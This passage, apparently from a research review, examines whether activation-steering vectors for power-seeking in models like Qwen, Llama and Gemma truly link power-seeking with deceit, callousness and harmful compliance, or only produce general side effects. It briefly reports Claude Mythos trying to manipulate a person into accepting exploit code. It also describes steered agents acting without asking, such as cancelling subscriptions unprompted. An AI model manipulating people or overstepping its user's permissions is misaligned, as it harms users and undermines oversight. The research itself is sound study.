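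Opus changed through training and Qwen through a vector at one layer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. One of the researchers also objected that Claude Mythos, a larger model, had tried to manipulate a person into accepting code with an exploit in it, which seems Machiavellian. The reader's second complaint was that the persona account is hard to refute, because anything a model does in a new setting can be attributed to yet another persona. The researchers plan to steer larger open models such as Kimi K3, and it would be useful to predict beforehand which traits should rise together in them. If the machine-versus-human part again raised power-seeking, narcissism and psychopathy together, well beyond the effect of a few dozen random vectors, small size would no longer explain why these traits rise together.

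## Side effects that are not specific to power-seeking

Steering a model toward something harmless, such as shorter answers, can change its other behaviors. If such steering makes the model more harmful, a similar increase in harm from a power-seeking vector is weak evidence that the model associates power with harm.

### How one behavior changes the others

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects across 67 ordinary behaviors, including asking clarifying questions, using analogies and showing empathy. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behavior they built a vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, then kept the vectors that reliably changed their intended behavior, about 50 per model. They added each vector at five strengths and had the model answer 96 prompts four times at each strength. A judge model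 then scored every answer for all 67 behaviors, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

The results form a large table with a row for each vector and a column for each scored behavior. To fill in an entry, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt:

slope = Σ(a − ā)s / Σ(a − ā)²

Here a is the steering strength, ā is the average strength, and s is the score. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied the result by the range of strengths.

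The largest effect in Gemma 3 4B came from a vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised initiative (volunteering suggestions the user didn't ask for) by 1.09 points. As an example of the calculation, suppose the average initiative scores for one prompt were 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.7 at strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The slope of the best-fit line is 0.027/0.001 = 27, and the range of strengths is 0.04, so initiative rises by 27 × 0.04 = 1.08 points.

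An entry could also differ from zero by luck, so Ong and colleagues compared the average slope with its standard error:

t = average slope / (standard deviation of the slopes / √96)

If the average is 27 and the standard deviation is 40, t is about 6.6. A t of about 2 would normally be enough to accept a single entry. But Gemma 3 4B has 3,432 entries to test, and about 170 would pass that threshold by chance. The researchers therefore used a stricter threshold that keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted entries below 5%.

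A third of the entries passed in Gemma 3 4B and about half in each of the other models, so steering toward one behavior changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though this check covered only six entries. In the workplace tests with Qwen3.6, however, a random vector had large effects.

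It is fairly common for two traits to rise together under steering, and comparing the result with a random-vector control can make it look more remarkable than it is.

### The entries nearest to power, deceit and callousness

None of the 67 behaviors is power-seeking, deceit, callousness or concern for status. Initiative is the closest to power-seeking, but offering an extra suggestion is very different from wanting control. Uncertainty disclosure (telling the user how sure the model is) is related to honesty. Empathy is roughly the opposite of callousness, and nothing on the list resembles a wish for admiration. The table shows the relevant results that Ong and colleagues highlight for Gemma 3 4B.

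| Steered toward | Behavior that changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation of policies | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Secure code | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Minimal answers | Initiative | −0.90 |
| Initiative | Giving examples | +0.91 |
| Thoroughness | Uncertainty disclosure | Rose |
| Uncertainty disclosure | Thoroughness | Fell |

Steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviors in this model, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed only 9. None of the nine strongest effects involves empathy.

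The last two rows show that the effect can depend on which behavior is steered. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, between 18% and 26% had opposite signs. A cosine can't predict this, because it is the same regardless of the order of the two vectors. Across the three models, even the best version of the cosine explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* also reports asymmetric effects among refusal, jailbreak and sycophancy behaviors, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Steering toward power could therefore make a model lie more even if steering toward lying made it seek power less.

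About 64% of the variation in the table follows a single pattern, which is how much the model elaborates. Some vectors make it take more initiative and give more examples and explanation, while others make it terse. A power-seeking vector could easily affect this too, and a judge has more chances to find something scheming in a long answer full of plans than in a two-line answer.

The size of a side effect also depends more on the behavior being scored than on the vector. The scored behavior alone explained between 34% and 49% of the variation in size, and the vector alone between 5% and 15%. Some behaviors simply change easily. If callousness is one of them, it will change under a power-seeking vector for the same reason that it changes under many others. A simple correction is

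specific change = change under the power vector − average change under unrelated vectors

If callousness rises by 0.30 points under the power vector and by an average of 0.22 points under other vectors, such as those for analogies and thoroughness, only 0.08 points of the increase are specific to power.

### Side effects in text and in activations

All these scores come from a judge reading the models' text, so they show that behaviors change together, but not that the models' internal representations of those behaviors also change together.

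Ong and colleagues also looked at activations, mainly to predict side effects without steering. They trained a probe to recognize each behavior in ordinary text, and a linear map W to estimate how a change at the steering layer carries forward to a layer four or five layers later. The predicted effect of vector v on a behavior with probe r is

predicted effect = (Wv)·r

In the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects, the predicted direction of change was correct 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

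They then steered the models and applied the same probes to the resulting activations. For each vector, they compared the probes' readings with the judge's scores across behaviors. The average rank correlation was between 0.33 and 0.45, although the scores were reliable enough to allow a correlation of at least 0.83. Refitting the probes on steered activations raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70. So the reading of a deception probe trained on ordinary text could rise under a power-seeking vector without the model's writing becoming much more deceptive, and the probe could also miss a real increase in deception.

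Another simple check is to reverse the vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling a model, including prompting and fine-tuning, in two sizes of Gemma 2. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. Weak steering sometimes improved scores it wasn't meant to affect, and reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains. General disruption should do similar damage in either direction, so it doesn't easily explain this result. Likewise, if steering toward power makes a model lie more, and general disruption isn't the cause, steering away from power should make it lie less.

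### The safety cost of a harmless vector

The best evidence of this kind for power-seeking concerns compliance with harmful requests. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B toward power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests under seven test conditions. They also developed a correction for the steering vectors and repeated the tests with it.

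The table shows the change in compliance from the unsteered model, in percentage points, averaged over the seven conditions. The number before each arrow is for the original vector, and the number after is for the corrected one. Some averages elsewhere in the paper differ from these by up to about three points.

| Steered toward | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | +8.8 → −6.1 | +12.8 → −3.5 | +1.7 → +0.5 |
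| Self-awareness | +10.3 → −10.0 | +21.1 → −0.2 | +9.9 → +0.1 |
| Corrigibility | +12.3 → −10.4 | +19.6 → −0.6 | +21.3 → +1.5 |
| *Compliance without steering* | *24.5%* | *9.0%* | *1.5%* |

Of the three original vectors, power-seeking raised harmful compliance the least in every model, less even than corrigibility, which is close to its opposite. Corrigibility may have raised it more because a model that defers to people may also defer to those who want something harmful. But if the ruthless villain were the main cause of these changes, power-seeking should have raised harmful compliance more than corrigibility did.

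Reversing the vectors had different effects in different models. Steering the Qwen models away from power-seeking lowered harmful compliance by 3 or 4 points on average, as one would expect if power-seeking and harmful compliance were linked. In Llama it raised compliance by 6.6 points, more than steering toward power did. Similarly, a larger Llama model endorsed more harm in Berg and Lulla's dilemmas whether they added or subtracted the dark features.

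Steering Qwen2.5 7B toward power-seeking raised harmful compliance by 8.8 points, but steering it toward conciseness, which has no obvious connection to cruelty, raised it by 8.0. Steering toward sycophancy raised it by 10.6 points, and steering toward short-sighted choices about rewards raised it by 4.2. Nearly all of the increase from power-seeking could therefore be an ordinary side effect of steering this model.

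### Removing the harm and keeping the power-seeking

Li and Kasneci corrected each vector v by removing a single direction r, which has a length of 1:

v* = v − (r·v)r

They then stretched the result back to the original length. In the toy layer from the beginning, where v = (3, 0, 4), removing the direction (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0, 4), which becomes (0, 0, 5) after stretching.

The hard part is finding r. An optimization procedure searched for a direction whose removal would make the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered one. The removal also had to leave the steered model's answers to trait-related questions close to what they were before the removal, and avoid causing extra refusals of harmless requests. Without these two conditions, the procedure could have succeeded by making the model refuse nearly everything.

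In Qwen2.5 7B, the power-seeking vector raised the judge's power-seeking score by 1.10 points on a ten-point scale before the correction and 1.11 points after it. With the corrected vector, harmful compliance fell below its unsteered level. In Llama, the original vector raised the probability of choosing the power-seeking answer in a multiple-choice test by 40 points, and the corrected vector raised it by 39. The link between power-seeking and harmful compliance in the original vector can therefore be weakened without losing the power-seeking effect, which would be unlikely if the models had a single representation for both.

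The separation is less clean in Qwen2.5 14B. The original vector raised that model's power-seeking score by 1.64 points. A mild correction kept 1.52 of those points and brought harmful compliance below the unsteered level. Stronger corrections reduced compliance a little further, but the strongest kept only 0.65 points. Removing more directions didn't help either. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing two directions instead of one cut the effect on power-seeking from 1.11 points to 0.49.

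Quite different vectors seem to share part of the removed component. The directions removed for the three main traits had pairwise cosines between 0.24 and 0.84, and the power-seeking direction tended to be the most distinct. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions and removed the average from the sycophancy vector, which they had not used to find those directions. This reduced the rise in harmful compliance from 10.6 to 4.7 points. The result suggests that some of the loss of safety has little to do with the trait a researcher is steering toward.

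The shared part could be an overlap with the model's tendency to refuse. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, found that steering could raise or lower jailbreak success by 50 percentage points or more, depending on the behavior, and attributed this to overlap with refusal directions. But removing the standard refusal direction recovered only 1.4 of the 10.5 points in Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over the three traits. Ong and colleagues found that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal. If refusal is the explanation, a single known direction doesn't capture it.

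Compliance is also a limited measure of harm, because a model can answer a dangerous question out of obedience rather than callousness, and these tests didn't measure lying. Researchers could adapt the method to look for a direction whose removal from a power-seeking vector stops the model from lying in a task with checkable facts, without changing its power-seeking. Finding one easily would be good evidence against a fixed link between power-seeking and deception. Repeated failure would be weaker evidence for a link, since the search might be at fault. *STR* (2026) offers another way to try to separate the two, by training a replacement for part of a network to preserve specified behavior under steering.

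### Different models, different side effects

Steering that causes a side effect in one model may not cause it in another. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested the results on 18 datasets. They steered the models to refuse less, invent fewer facts and show less bias, but did not steer them toward power. The side effects depended on the combination of steering method, model and target behavior.

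Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Removing refusals made Llama's moral judgments considerably worse in some cases but hardly affected Qwen's. Even within Llama, one method for reducing baseless claims also reduced claims that contradict a supplied text, while another method increased them. Finding that a power-seeking vector makes Llama callous would therefore be weak evidence about Qwen, and perhaps also about a power-seeking vector that someone else built for Llama.

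### Five traits and one tendency to act

Besides elaborate answers and weaker refusals, another shared side effect in models that act as agents may be a general readiness to act without asking. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to steer five traits separately in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference to the user.

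Yap wrote pairs of prompts that called for a lot or a little of each trait and ran the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe w then learned to tell the two sides apart from the autoencoder's features. Yap turned the probe into a steering vector by adding up the features' directions, weighted by the probe:

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

The tests consisted of 50 tasks in which the model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Each task was run under one unsteered condition and 35 steered ones, for a total of 1,800 runs. Without steering, the model was hesitant, and 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

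At strength 2, the autonomy vector reduced questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The effect on these other calls was largest at strength 3, with a d of 1.04. Unlike the very large values in Berg and Lulla's study, this d compares the change with differences among 50 tasks, so it does indicate a large effect. At strength 5, the model stopped using tools.

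Yap then measured what each vector did to the other traits. The table gives d at strength 2.

| Vector | Asks no questions ("autonomy") | Other tool calls ("tool use") | Number of turns ("persistence") | Share of calls that run code or write files ("risk") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool-use eagerness | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
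| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five vectors made the model ask fewer questions, including the one for deference. Yap concludes that they mainly move the model along a single "agency axis", from deferring to the user toward acting independently. The vectors still differed in the kind of action they produced. At their most effective settings, 48% of tool calls under autonomy steering ran code, while 88% of those under tool-use steering were web searches.

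However, the table overstates the evidence for a single axis. A run counts as autonomous if the model asks no questions, even if it does nothing at all. The score of 1.29 is exactly what would result if the model asked questions in 23 of the 50 unsteered runs and in none of the 50 steered runs. The two vectors with that score also shortened the runs and produced few extra tool calls, so they may have made the model passive rather than independent. Deference needs no separate column because its score is the autonomy score with the sign reversed. The evidence for a shared readiness to act therefore comes mostly from the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors. Without a random-vector control, it also remains possible that strong steering in almost any direction makes this model ask fewer questions.

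### Unrelated directions with the same effect

The five vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 0.086 between any two. Most belong to different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret. The autonomy and tool-use eagerness vectors came from neighboring layers and had a cosine of only 0.074, yet both made the model act more and ask less. The toxic persona and sarcastic fiction features in GPT-4o were also nearly perpendicular and raised power-seeking by similar amounts.

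Two perpendicular steering vectors can have the same side effect if a later layer responds to both. Suppose that layer computes readiness to act by adding the first two numbers in the activations, which is the same as taking their dot product with r = (1, 1, 0). The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, with a cosine of zero, but adding either one to the activations raises the result by 1. Similarly, a power-seeking vector and a deception vector could be perpendicular and still both make a model more willing to act behind its user's back.

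A probe can predict a trait well even when steering with its vector doesn't produce that trait. Yap found that the risk-calibration probe explained 79.5% of the variation in whether new prompts called for a lot or a little of the trait. The tool-use probe, from the same layer and autoencoder, explained 79.2%. Steering with the tool-use vector made the model use more tools. Steering with the risk-calibration vector suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions, and in the main test condition the model made no tool calls in 70% of the tasks. Yap concludes that the risk-calibration direction predicts the trait but doesn't cause it, which is a starker example of the gap between detection and steering that Sadeghi and Becker measured.

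"No causal effect" is a little too strong, since the vector clearly changed the model's behavior and the table shows a small rise in the risk score. But the vector did not make the agent bolder. A power-seeking direction could fail in the same way, by accurately detecting prompts about power without contributing to the model's pursuit of power.

The autonomy vector had no significant effect when Yap added it only while the model was writing, but it did when Yap added it while the model was reading the prompt. This difference may be specific to the model's unusual design, which carries information forward in a running summary. Still, an experiment that steers only during writing could miss a real link.

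### Independence that looks like ruthlessness

These results suggest another explanation for why steered models seem villainous. A power-seeking vector may mainly make a model act on its own initiative, and a judge may read that independence as ruthlessness. This is quite likely, given the prompts used to build such vectors. In the four-model study, for example, the power-seeking direction came partly from a contrast with full deference to human oversight, so it probably includes a good deal of independence.

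An assistant told to bring a team's spending under budget might ask which subscriptions it may cancel. After steering, it might instead cancel the three most expensive ones and report the savings. A judge could easily give the second response high scores for seeking control and disregarding colleagues, even though the assistant did not lie or act for its own benefit.

Yap's risk score has a similar ambiguity. It counts running code or writing a file as risky, and it rose by 0.94 under the autonomy vector. But many of the tasks may have called for running code, so the score could have risen because the model became more useful, even if it was no more reckless.

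Greater independence doesn't explain all the results. It wouldn't naturally make a model report more pleasure in others' suffering, as Llama 3.3 70B did when steered with the Dark Triad features. It also can't explain why the power-seeking vector made Qwen2.5 comply with more harmful requests, since compliance is, if anything, the opposite of independence. Nobody scored Yap's agents for power-seeking, deceit or callousness, so the explanation remains untested.

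This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could build an independence vector from harmless decisions that affect nobody else, such as choosing a file format with or without asking first. They would steer one copy of a model with this vector and another with the power-seeking vector, adjust the strengths until both copies asked equally few questions, and give them the same tasks. If the judge's ruthlessness score rose by 30 points under the power-seeking vector, 25 under the independence vector and 5 under random vectors, only 5 of the 30 points could be attributed to power-seeking. Counting lies and harmful choices without a judge would show whether those 5 points reflected a difference in behavior or only the judge's impression.
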